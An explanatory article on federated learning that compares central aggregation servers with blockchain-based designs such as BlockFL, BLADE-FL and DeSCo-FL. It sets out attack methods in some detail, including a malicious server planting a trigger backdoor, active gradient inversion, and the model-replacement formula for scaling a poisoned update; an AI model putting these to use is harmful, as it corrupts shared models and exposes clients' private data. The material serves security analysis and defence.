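# Replacing the central aggregator in federated learning with a peer-to-peer blockchain: single points of failure and malicious clients

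## Federated learning, its central server and its untrusted clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only an update, which is the change in the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). The server, or aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared version, the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for use on mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Google later used it in its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple used it in its own keyboard and to recognise the phrase "Hey Siri". Hospitals and banks are also interested in it because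 the law often prevents them from pooling their records.

Clients trust the server to combine their updates honestly and to keep running, and the server has to trust the clients because it cannot see the data behind their updates. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to do without the server. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning*, divide the resulting systems into those in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours and those that hand the server's work to a blockchain, a record shared by many computers. Any such system faces two separate questions: whether it combines the updates correctly, and whether those updates should be included in the model at all.

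### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, each of which begins with the server selecting clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for Android phones in which a device checks in for training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands of devices can check in within one time window, and the server typically picks a few hundred. It sends each of them the current global model and a program that specifies the training.

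Each client then trains locally. It splits its data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, adjusts the parameters $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the model's error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures error; $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest; and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. After one or more passes over its data, the client uploads the result. The server waits for a set time, ignores late results, and abandons the round if too few clients have reported. Otherwise it averages the results it received and sends the new global model to the next selection of clients. Training a typical model for phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days.

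The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total over the clients in $S_t$, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that client $k$ sends back. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples would get the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Many systems transmit the update $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ in place of the whole model. The server then computes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\, u_k$, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to one.

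McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on separate small samples of handwritten digits, then averaged each pair's parameters. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on that effect, so every client in a round should receive the same starting model. The method lets clients do much more training between uploads, and in the same experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that takes one gradient step per round.

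### Why honest updates differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. If all the examples were dealt out to clients at random, each client would hold a small representative sample, and honest clients would send similar updates. Real clients rarely hold such samples, and the *Advances and Open Problems* survey distinguishes several ways in which their data are non-IID. People write the same words with different slant and stroke width. Photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. The same label can cover very different things, such as houses in different countries, and people with different tastes can label the same sentence differently. Clients also hold very unequal amounts of data.

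Differences between clients' data make both training and security harder. An update far from the others may come from an attacker or from an honest hospital with an unusual group of patients. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, note that an aggregator can struggle to tell sabotage from a client with unusual data. If the aggregator rejects every unusual update, it loses some of the variety that federated learning is meant to capture.

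### What the server does and how it can fail

The server selects the clients, distributes the model and the training program, enforces the deadline, collects the updates, computes their average, applies it to the model and stores the result. The server's operator chooses the kind of model and the settings, monitors training and decides when to stop. Someone still has to make these decisions if the server is removed. *Advances and Open Problems* points out that even a fully decentralised system may need a central authority to set up the task and debug it.

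The server can crash. The same survey calls it a potential "single point of failure", and Gabrielli and colleagues list crashes first among its problems. For crashes alone, however, conventional engineering already has good remedies. Bonawitz and colleagues describe Google's server as a collection of many small processes. If a process that aggregates updates crashes, the round loses only the devices connected to that process. If the process in charge of a round fails, a supervising process restarts the round from the last saved model, and if the supervising process fails, a further layer replaces it. *Papaya* (2021), which describes another large-scale system, reports that the system typically takes 30 seconds to recover after losing its coordinator, and that clients already at work continue during that time.

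More recently, *DIST-FL* (2026) measured the effect of crashes on training directly, using an aggregator spread over nine servers, one of which acted as leader. When four of the other servers crashed and recovered, the accuracy curve barely changed. Switching to a new leader stalled training for about one second. When eight of the nine crashed at once, training stopped. None of these results required a public blockchain, so crash tolerance alone does not justify one. However, if a single company owns all the servers, it can still switch them off together or change what they compute.

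In a second kind of failure, the server keeps running but computes or distributes a false model. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, note that a corrupted aggregator may publish an average that does not match the updates, tamper with intermediate steps, or omit, replace and re-weight contributions. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions servers that skip part of the computation to save resources, as well as servers that plant hidden behaviour in the model.

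Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DABS*, simulated the worse case, a malicious server. Their system trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten of them active in each round. Without access to the clients' data, the server used unrelated public images to train a very narrow network that reacted only to a small white patch. Every ten rounds, it overwrote a small part of the global model with this network. By the end, the model assigned every image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than half a percentage point. When a single malicious client tried the same attack with non-IID data, it succeeded on 84% of images with the patch and lowered the model's accuracy by more than three points. The server has the advantage because its changes are not averaged with anyone else's.

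A server can also cheat by sending different models to different clients in the same round. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, used this to defeat secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that the numbers cancel in the sum. Pasquini and colleagues sent the genuine model to one target and gave everyone else a model with parameters rigged to produce a gradient of zero, so the sum equaled the target's update. The attack works with any number of clients and doesn't require breaking the cryptography. Comparing the models that clients received would expose it, and a record that all clients can read makes this easy.

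These demonstrations took place in laboratories, so they show what a server could do but are little evidence of how often operators do it. Even an honest operator's server can be misused, because an outsider who breaks into it gains the same powers. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in the company's FLARE toolkit for federated learning. An attacker with limited access could send a malicious message over the network and possibly run code on the machine that decoded it. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity and affected every version before 2.7.2. NVIDIA did not specify whether servers, clients or both were exposed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by the day after publication.

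A blockchain is one way to address false computation by the aggregator, but there are alternatives. Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, attach cryptographic tags to the updates so that clients can check the server's sum without seeing one another's contributions. Lesaignoux and colleagues also verify the filtering step, by requiring a single aggregator to prove that it filtered out suspicious updates and averaged the rest by the published rule. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they studied. Clients can detect cheating by such an aggregator, but it can still crash or refuse to work.

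The last way the server can fail is by spying on its clients. An update contains traces of the data that produced it, and gradient inversion is an attempt to reconstruct that data from the update. In the basic, passive attack, the server follows the rules, but its operator searches for an artificial input $x$ whose gradient matches the observed gradient $g$ as closely as possible, for instance by minimising $\lVert \nabla \ell(x) - g \rVert^2$. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried a strengthened version on modern image models and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in well-tuned systems, even when the client trained on one image at a time. Their finding applies only to images and to attackers who have no separate model of what the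 client's data look like.

An active attacker does much better. For one neuron $i$ in a fully connected layer, with weights $W_i$, bias $b_i$ and output $z_i = W_i x + b_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the input $x$ exactly if only one example in the batch activated that neuron. A malicious server can choose parameters that make this likely. Earlier attacks of this kind usually had to insert an extra layer, which a client could notice. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered only the weights and biases of a standard model, recovered the values entering a deeper layer, and reconstructed the original examples from those values. Their reconstructions of images, text and audio were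 up to seven times better than earlier ones by a standard measure of fidelity, and the attack still worked against five kinds of defence, including secure aggregation. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that clients may detect attacks by malicious servers if they inspect the models they receive. However, few clients can tell whether a weight has been tampered with unless they can recompute the average themselves.

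Valadi and colleagues describe how fear of spying affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might allow one participant to reconstruct another's private information, and the project ended without an extension. If a blockchain lets anyone recompute the global model, a server can no longer slip in rigged parameters. But the simplest way to recompute it requires the individual updates, and a ledger that publishes those gives every reader the material for a passive attack.

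### Malicious clients

Clients pose a different threat. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) explain that an attacker who takes over a single phone controls its training data and procedure, can rewrite the resulting model before sending it, and can change tactics from round to round. They argue that with millions of participants, no operator can be sure that all are honest. Google's system uses Android's attestation mechanism to check that a device and its software are genuine, but Bonawitz and colleagues concede that this does not protect against attackers who feed false data to unmodified phones.

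In data poisoning, the simplest attack, the client trains correctly on false data. For example, it might label images of a handwritten 7 as 1, which is called label flipping. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly, which allows changes that no real data would produce.

Attackers can use either method to reduce the model's general accuracy or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something already present in the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete the opening of a particular sentence with a word they chose. A backdoored model performs normally on all other inputs, so checking for a drop in accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

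Clients can also free-ride, contributing little and still receiving the same final model. *Advances and Open Problems* describes this as a worry for companies that train a model together with their competitors. In the simplest form, a client returns the model it received without changing it and claims to have trained it. This hardly harms the model, but it gives others less reason to take part, and it becomes more tempting once a system pays clients for their work.

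### Model replacement

Averaging gives some natural protection against poison, because one client among many has only a small share of the result. An attacker who knows this can cancel it. Suppose that $m$ clients take part in a round with equal weights, so that

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

The attacker controls client $m$ and wants the next global model to be $X$, a model with a backdoor. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

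$$u_m = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the last term. Late in training, however, the global model has almost settled, and the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero. That leaves

$$u_m \approx m\,(X - w_t)$$

The attacker trains the backdoored model $X$, subtracts the current global model and multiplies the difference by the number of clients. The server divides by the same number, so the global model becomes $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who named this technique model replacement, derived it for servers that also apply their own learning rate $\eta$. The factor is then $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the total number of participants rather than examples. An attacker who knows neither number can increase the factor each round and observe how well the backdoor works. Weighting clients by their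 number of examples does not prevent the attack, because a client with $n_k$ of the $n$ examples can multiply by $n/n_k$. If the server trusts clients to report how much data they hold, overstating the amount has the same effect as sending a larger update.

The image-classification experiments used 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round. One attacker, active in a single round with a scaling factor of 100, immediately brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Under the same conditions, data poisoning without scaling failed to plant the backdoor. When attackers could return in later rounds, controlling 1% of participants was as effective as controlling 20% and using poisoned data alone. In the word-prediction task, which had about 80,000 participants, eight malicious participants were enough to make the backdoor work half the time.

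There are some reasons to discount these figures. A backdoor from a single round fades as honest clients keep training, though one of the weaker word-prediction examples still worked more than 20 rounds later. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems than slow, repeated poisoning, because it requires a stronger attacker. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which several well-known poisoning attacks were much less effective under realistic training conditions. An aggregator that can see individual updates can also easily spot one 100 times the normal size, which is why later attackers learned to disguise theirs. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, which protects clients from a spying server but also hides poisoned updates from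 it.

### Ten clients and a thousand computers

A small example separates the two questions. Suppose that ten clients hold equal amounts of data and that the model has a single parameter. Nine honest clients send the updates 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and so on up to 0.14. These add up to 0.90, and their mean is 0.10. The tenth client is an attacker and sends −5. The mean of all ten is then

$$\frac{0.90 - 5}{10} = -0.41$$

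One attacker among ten clients has reversed the direction of the average update and increased its size. The attacker can also choose the resulting model, because it can produce any mean $X$ by sending $10X - 0.90$. A free-rider who sent 0 would only have reduced the mean to 0.09.

Suppose a thousand honest computers replace the server. Each receives the same ten numbers, averages them and gets −0.41. Their agreement proves that nobody tampered with the sum, but not that −5 belonged in it. Replicating the aggregator therefore does not remove poisoned updates.

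Repeating the aggregation on many computers does help against a false aggregator. If a lone server received the nine honest updates and announced a mean of 0.30, its clients would have no way to know it was wrong. If a thousand computers averaged the same updates and one announced 0.30, the other 999 would report 0.10 and the false result would stand out. Protection from the −5 update has to come from the aggregation rule. The median of the ten values, for instance, is 0.095, close to the honest mean. Such rules are called robust aggregation, and they include medians and selection methods such as Krum. Lesaignoux and colleagues observe that these defences assume the aggregator carries them out honestly. A system exposed to both threats therefore needs a sound rule and some assurance that the aggregator follows it.

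### The parts of a blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers, called nodes, each hold in full. It consists of blocks of data in a fixed order, linked by a hash function. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing a single character of the data produces an entirely different string. García-Márquez and colleagues write the identifier of block $b_i$ as $H(b_i)$, where $H$ is the hash function. Block $b_i$ also contains the identifier of block $b_{i-1}$. If someone alters block 40, its identifier no longer matches the one stored in block 41, so every node can detect the change and fetch an intact copy from another node. The links do not show whether the data was sound when it was added, so a ledger preserves an update of −5 just as it does any other.

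With no one in charge, the nodes need a consensus mechanism, a procedure for agreeing on the next block. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, nodes compete to find a number that gives the new block a hash of a rare form. Finding this number takes a great many guesses, but other nodes can check it with a single hash. Anyone who wants to rewrite an old block must redo the work for that block and all later ones, faster than the rest of the network extends the chain. Proof of work is secure as long as honest nodes hold most of the computing power, but it uses that power on puzzles that serve no other purpose, and García-Márquez and colleagues note that many regard the amount of computation as prohibitive for federated learning.

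Proof of stake bases a node's influence on money instead of computing power. Nodes deposit currency, and a larger deposit gives a node a better chance of proposing a block, or gives its vote more weight. Many such systems confiscate part of the deposit when a node provably breaks the rules, which is called slashing. Proof of stake uses little energy, but it usually requires a currency and worthwhile rewards, which a group of hospitals may not want to create.

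Byzantine fault-tolerant voting suits a group whose members know one another. A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including telling different partners different lies. In the standard design, $3f+1$ nodes can tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, and a block becomes final once $2f+1$ nodes have voted for it. With ten nodes, three may be dishonest and seven votes are necessary. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. Since an honest node never votes for two conflicting blocks, two such blocks cannot both become final. Tolerating $f$ crashes but no Byzantine behavior takes only $2f+1$ nodes, so nine servers can survive the loss of four.

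Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that every node executes on the same inputs. A contract can run federated averaging once enough updates have arrived, and pay or penalise clients without an administrator. It can use only what participants submit, and the clients' training data stay off the ledger by design, so it cannot inspect the data for flipped labels.

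## How a blockchain takes over the server's work

Without a server, something else has to collect the updates, decide which ones count in the current round, add them up and give every client the same result. A blockchain can decide which updates count because its nodes agree on the contents of every block. The addition can happen almost anywhere, and the designs differ mainly in who does it.

*Wait or Not to Wait* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts these systems by how far the clients and the blockchain's nodes overlap. In a fully coupled system, the clients keep the ledger and aggregate the updates. In a semi-coupled system, the clients only train, and separate blockchain nodes aggregate the updates. In a loosely coupled system, the blockchain provides a service such as access control or reputation scores, so an ordinary server may still aggregate the updates. *FLock* (Chen, Dong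 and colleagues) points out that many blockchain-based proposals still depend on a single aggregation server.

### Every device computes the sum

*Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes BlockFL, one of the earliest of these systems. Its participants are devices, which train the model, and miners, which maintain the ledger. The miners can be separate machines, such as mobile base stations, or devices picked at random.

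In each round, each device trains on its own data and sends its update and training time to a randomly chosen miner. The miners exchange updates and check them. Each miner copies those that pass into a draft block until the block is full or a time limit expires, then starts on a proof-of-work puzzle. The first miner to solve it sends its block to the others, which stop their own attempts and add that block to their copies of the ledger. Every device then downloads the block, which contains all the individual updates, and computes their weighted average itself.

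The winning miner chooses which updates enter the block, but each device adds up the updates itself, so it doesn't have to trust the miner's arithmetic. If a device makes a mistake in the sum, it spoils only its own copy of the global model. Kim and colleagues also simulated miners that had a 5% chance of corrupting the combined updates. The errors reached only the devices attached to the faulty miner, and those devices could recover by continuing to train with the others.

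The miners' check is much weaker than the arithmetic. It compares the number of examples a device claims to have used with the time it spent training, so a device that claims a huge dataset after a second's work looks suspicious. Kim and colleagues suggest using protected hardware to make the reported times reliable. But the check ignores the content of the update, so the attacker who sent −5 in the earlier example would pass it by training for a plausible length of time.

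Proof of work also creates a problem that a server does not have. If two miners solve the puzzle at nearly the same moment, some nodes may add one block and some the other. This is a fork, and it would leave devices training from different global models. BlockFL restarts the round when a fork occurs, so the difficulty of the puzzle affects how long training takes. Suppose that each of $N$ miners finds blocks at an average rate $\lambda$, that miners spend a time $T$ collecting updates, and that $S$ is the total of the times the winning block needs to reach each of the other miners. The first solution takes $1/(\lambda N)$ on average, and the chance of avoiding a fork is $e^{-\lambda S}$, so a round needs $e^{\lambda S}$ attempts on average. The expected time to an accepted block is then approximately

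$$\left(T + \frac{1}{\lambda N}\right) e^{\lambda S}$$

Suppose there are ten miners, with a collection time of 0.05 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds to each of the other nine miners, so that $S = 0.9$. With a hard puzzle ($\lambda = 0.1$ per second), a block takes about 1.15 seconds, most of it spent on guessing. With a very easy puzzle ($\lambda = 3$), it takes about 1.24 seconds because most attempts end in a fork. At a rate of 0.8, it takes 0.36 seconds. Kim and colleagues derived a formula for the best rate, and its predictions came within 1.5% of the shortest time in their simulations. The simulations used ten devices and ten miners on a simple regression problem, with updates smaller than a kilobyte. Without faults, adding miners slowed training because each new miner had to receive and check the same material.

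### Clients that train and mine

*Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients* (2020) describes a system in which the clients do the mining themselves, so the group doesn't need to recruit or pay an outside network of miners. In each round, every client trains a model, shares it with the others and competes to produce the round's single block. When one client finds a solution, the others check it and add the block to their own ledgers. Each client then has all the verified models and can aggregate them, and the system doesn't depend on any single client.

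A client that both trains and mines has to divide its computing power between the two. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (2021) derives an upper bound on the model's loss and uses it to find the best division. The calculation includes, as a special case, a conventional system in which some machines only train and others only mine. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to early 2026, the analysis relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that all clients have equally powerful hardware. A network that includes both phones and hospital servers would not satisfy that assumption.

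Publishing every model also makes free-riding easier. A lazy client can copy another client's weights, add a little noise to disguise them and submit the result as its own work. According to Nguyen and colleagues, BLADE-FL uses pseudo-noise sequences (random-looking but reproducible patterns) to help identify and penalise clients that contribute nothing. *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020) reports that BLADE-FL removes the single point of failure, but lists lazy clients, privacy and the allocation of computing power as problems that come with the new design.

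Nguyen and colleagues built a small system in which every participant trains, mines blocks and aggregates models. Three peers on a private Ethereum network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each peer tested the possible combinations of the three models on its own test data and could start the next round from the best one, so different peers could hold different global models. With a neural network of 5.3 million parameters, averaging all three models gave about 85% accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 86% under a central server. But mining and training together exhausted the peers' resources, which Nguyen and colleagues say had not happened in similar simulations. Each peer was a virtual machine with 6 GB of memory, and all three ran on the same computer.

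### Elected aggregators and committees

If every client repeats the same sum, most of the work is redundant. A client that has been offline may also have to search the ledger for the latest updates. *Decentralized coordination for resilient federated learning* (Ferretti, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by letting a smart contract choose one client as the aggregator and replace it if it fails. Its system, DeSCo-FL, runs on a permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can join.

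The contract's creator registers the members and publishes the initial model. Each client trains the model, encrypts its update so that only the current aggregator can read it, and uploads the result to IPFS, a peer-to-peer file store. The client then registers a hash of the file with the contract. Once every client has registered a hash, the contract notifies the aggregator, which downloads the files, checks them against their hashes, averages the updates and publishes the new model in the same way.

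A missing client could hold up the round indefinitely, because a smart contract cannot run on its own when a deadline passes. DeSCo-FL therefore lets any member report that time has run out. The contract checks that the deadline has passed, accepts only one report per member, and continues the round without the missing updates once enough members have reported. If the aggregator stops responding, similar reports trigger the election of a new one.

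Ferretti and colleagues simulated 30 nodes under three rules for electing the aggregator: taking turns, choosing the node that had been online longest, and choosing the one that had served most often. When all nodes were equally likely to fail, training finished soonest with taking turns. Choosing the node online longest was clearly slowest, because time online did not predict reliability in that simulation. When some nodes were more reliable than others, choosing by time online almost always selected the reliable ones.

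These elections handle nodes that stop working, but not an aggregator that publishes a false average, because Ferretti and colleagues assume that nodes either work correctly or stop. Clients can use the hash on the ledger to check that they received the file the aggregator uploaded, but not to check how the aggregator produced it. Only the aggregator can decrypt the individual updates, so the other clients cannot repeat the calculation.

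FED-BC uses smart contracts to coordinate training and manage cryptographic keys, while the clients exchange models among themselves. Gabrielli and colleagues describe a logical ring in which each client trains and passes updates to the next. Training is supposed to continue when some clients drop out, but too many departures can break the ring into fragments. The evaluation used handwritten digits and focused on accuracy, with little analysis of deliberate attacks.

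*GFL* (2020) also arranges its participants in a ring, but divides them into trusted and untrusted nodes. A hash function assigns each node a position between 0 and $2^{32}-1$. An untrusted node sends its model to the first trusted node it finds going clockwise. If the trusted nodes lie close together, one of them may receive most of the models, so GFL gives each of them additional "virtual" positions to spread the load. The trusted nodes then share the server's work by filtering and merging the models they have received and averaging the results among themselves.

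FLock, by Chen and colleagues, also uses a committee but keeps the updates secret from its members. A client splits each number in its update into random-looking shares and sends one to each aggregator. The aggregators calculate a robust combination from the shares without any of them seeing the original update. They work in a state channel, where a group transacts privately and the blockchain records only the channel's opening and closing. They agree on the result there by Byzantine fault-tolerant voting. Biscotti, an earlier system, draws its committees from the clients and changes the members over time.

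### Contracts that do the arithmetic

A smart contract can also compute the global model directly. BAFFLE, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, works this way and has no aggregator. No participant can announce a false sum, but every node has to repeat the calculation. Nguyen and colleagues list the extra computation and communication among BAFFLE's main difficulties.

*Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues) runs the contract inside enclaves on Secret Network, a public blockchain. An enclave is a sealed area of a node's Intel processor that is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Clients encrypt their updates, the enclave decrypts them, and the contract stores them until it has enough to start a round. The contract then applies a robust aggregation rule (Krum, the median or a mean that leaves out the extremes) and releases only the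 new global model.

Secret Network's contracts handle only whole numbers, so clients have to scale and round their parameters before sending them. Rounding loses some precision, but whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. With floating-point numbers, two machines that add the same values in different orders can get slightly different totals. Their hashes of the model would then differ, and honest nodes could appear to disagree.

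### What goes on the chain

Storing updates on a blockchain is expensive because every full node keeps every block. A model with 1.66 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up about 6.6 MB. If 50 clients each submit an update of that size in 100 rounds, the ledger grows by

$$50 \times 100 \times 6.64\ \text{MB} \approx 33\ \text{GB}$$

on every full copy. If all 50 clients keep a copy, they store about 1.7 TB between them. Traffic increases as well. Under a central server, a client downloads one global model of 6.6 MB per round. In a design like BlockFL, it downloads a block of 50 updates, or 332 MB.

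Most systems therefore store the models off the ledger and record only a hash and a reference to the file. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long regardless of the model's size, so the hashes of the 5,000 updates above would add only 160 kB to the ledger, plus the references. *SecureBFL* (Vansnick, Collier and Mahmoudi) stores models this way. *Blockchain-based Approaches for Secure Federated Learning* (de Souza, Camilo and colleagues) measures how larger transactions slow a ledger down and recommends the same approach.

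Anyone who downloads a file can use the hash to check that it is the one the client registered, but the hash can't recover a lost file. A file on IPFS, a network for finding and sharing files, is available only while a reachable node has a copy. DeSCo-FL reduces the risk of broken references by making clients finish the upload before they register the hash, but a file can still disappear afterwards. If all the remaining copies are on one company's machines, the group depends on that storage provider instead of an aggregation server.

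Ferretti and colleagues measured uploads through their own IPFS node and through Infura, a commercial service. With ten clients, their own node was about 50 times faster on average. With 80 clients, it was only about twice as fast, because its average upload time rose nineteenfold while Infura's stayed roughly the same. Their node never failed, whereas Infura rejected up to 5% of uploads in some tests. The files were only 10 kB each, so these tests are weak evidence of how either would perform with models of several megabytes.

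### Measured delays and costs

In experiments by Akram and colleagues, a client took about four seconds to submit its update to Secret Network. The contract then took 0.10 to 0.12 seconds to aggregate the updates of ten clients training a small medical model. For 15 clients and a digit classifier with 79,510 parameters, aggregation took 2.6 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the aggregation rule. SABLE, which performs a similar calculation on encrypted numbers without protected hardware, took about 1,040 seconds for the same task. Protected hardware makes private aggregation practical at this scale, although the classifier is tiny by current standards.

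De Souza and colleagues tested Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain for organisations. Four clients issuing 100 transactions at the same time needed about 6.25 seconds, and throughput ranged from 13 to 16 transactions per second depending on model size. In a separate test, a client was ready to send an update every 0.5 to 1 second. At those rates, between 7 and 16 clients would saturate the ledger. De Souza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the blockchain is not a bottleneck and could serve hundreds of clients per organisation. Their conclusion depends on keeping models off the chain and on the much higher throughput reached in other tests of Fabric. Larger models would also help, because clients would spend longer training between transactions.

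FLock handled 25 aggregators and 100 clients, and completed one private aggregation of a ResNet image model in under two minutes, with about 5 GB of communication. At that speed, aggregation would take over three hours in a training run of 100 rounds. Banks or hospitals that train a model once a month could accept this, but phones on mobile networks could not exchange that much data.

Vansnick and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a central server, training an image classifier with 18 clients for 50 rounds. When no client was malicious, accuracy was almost the same (84.5% with the central system and 84.0% with the blockchain system, SecureBFL). Data transfer rose from 7.8 GB with the central system to 48 GB with SecureBFL, about six times as much, and energy use rose from 0.33 to 0.94 megajoules, nearly three times as much. The blockchain accounts for only part of these increases,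 because SecureBFL also splits models into secret shares within small clusters of clients, and the central system did not.

### What can still fail

BlockFL and BLADE-FL remove the need for one particular machine to compute the average. Many of these papers claim to have eliminated the single point of failure, but that term also covers any component whose compromise or dishonesty can corrupt the whole system, and several components may still fit that definition.

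The first block in the ledger has no earlier block to refer to, so members must obtain it from a source they trust. In a permissioned network, the people who set it up also decide who may join. A false membership list or a backdoored initial model would reach every participant, and consensus would preserve it. Members can reduce this risk by inspecting the starting conditions together and signing them, but they have to do this before the blockchain can offer any protection.

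The owner of a smart contract can keep considerable power after training begins. In DeSCo-FL, the administrator opens and closes the process, adds members and can change the number of reports needed to declare a failure. Ferretti and colleagues acknowledge that if most nodes fail at once, someone outside the protocol has to intervene. In the system of Akram and colleagues, the owner can add or remove clients and deactivate the contract at any time. An attacker who steals the owner's key gains the same powers. The group could require several members to approve each administrative action, but neither design does so by default.

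Running a contract on many nodes protects against faults in individual machines, but if the contract has a bug, every node will run it and agree on the wrong result. Similarly, if someone finds a way to read or alter the contents of Intel's enclaves, using a hundred nodes with the same vulnerability does not help much. Blockchains also make deployed code hard to change, so a contract needs either an upgrade procedure, which gives somebody power over it, or an agreement among its users to move to a new one.

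Fees can stop training even when every node works. On Secret Network, the cost of submitting an update grows with the number already waiting in the contract. If the first update costs $x$, Akram and colleagues estimate that the $N$th costs $Nx$, which makes the total for a round

$$x + 2x + \dots + Nx = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,x$$

Ten clients would pay $55x$ in total, and 100 clients would pay $5{,}050x$. The network rejects transactions whose fees are too high, so the contract may never receive enough updates to begin aggregating, which would stall the round.

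The leader of a round is a more temporary weak point. A winning miner can leave out an honest client's update, and a leader in a voting protocol can delay a block until the others replace it. Such interference usually lasts only one round because the next leader is likely to be someone else, but it lasts longer if the pool of leaders is small. With three miners of equal power, as in the experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, any two hold most of the computing power and can rewrite recent blocks together. Kim and colleagues found that the chance of one malicious miner overtaking the honest chain soon falls to almost zero, but only if the honest miners have more computing power than the attacker.

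Public blockchains can also be more concentrated than their number of users suggests. Secret Network allows at most 100 block-producing validators, and at least two thirds of them must agree on a block. If 34 of 100 equally weighted validators went offline, the network would stop, even if many clients were still training.

Gabrielli and colleagues likewise found that many designs across the field shift trust to miners or validators, "creating a new hierarchy resembling centralized FL", and that blockchains often serve mainly as a log that takes over part of the server's role. GFL is the clearest example of such a hierarchy, since its untrusted majority depends on a trusted minority. A hierarchy can still be an improvement, because five organisations are harder to corrupt or shut down than one if they are truly independent and the protocol lets the honest ones overrule the others, though using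 a blockchain does not guarantee either condition.

### Replicated servers

A group that is mainly worried about crashes can run $2f+1$ copies of an ordinary server to survive $f$ crashes. With five servers, a new global model counts as saved once three of them have stored it. If any two crash, at least one of those three is still running, so the latest model is not lost. Raft, a widely used protocol, works on this principle. De Souza and colleagues used Raft to order transactions in their Fabric prototype, so its block ordering tolerated crashed nodes but not dishonest ones.

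The group needs $3f+1$ servers to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones, so seven hospitals could each run an aggregator and tolerate two that cheat. The servers would first vote on which updates belong to the round, since honest servers with different inputs would compute different averages. Each would then calculate the global model and sign the result. A client that receives matching results from three servers can accept them, because at least one of the three must be honest.

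This arrangement protects the sum as well as BlockFL does when at most two of the seven servers are faulty, and it requires no mining, currency or permanent archive. However, the hospitals have to know who the seven members are, and an attacker who can enrol extra servers under false names could exceed the limit of two faulty servers. A permissioned blockchain with Byzantine fault-tolerant voting has the same restriction. The main difference is that the blockchain also keeps a linked history of everything the group has agreed on.

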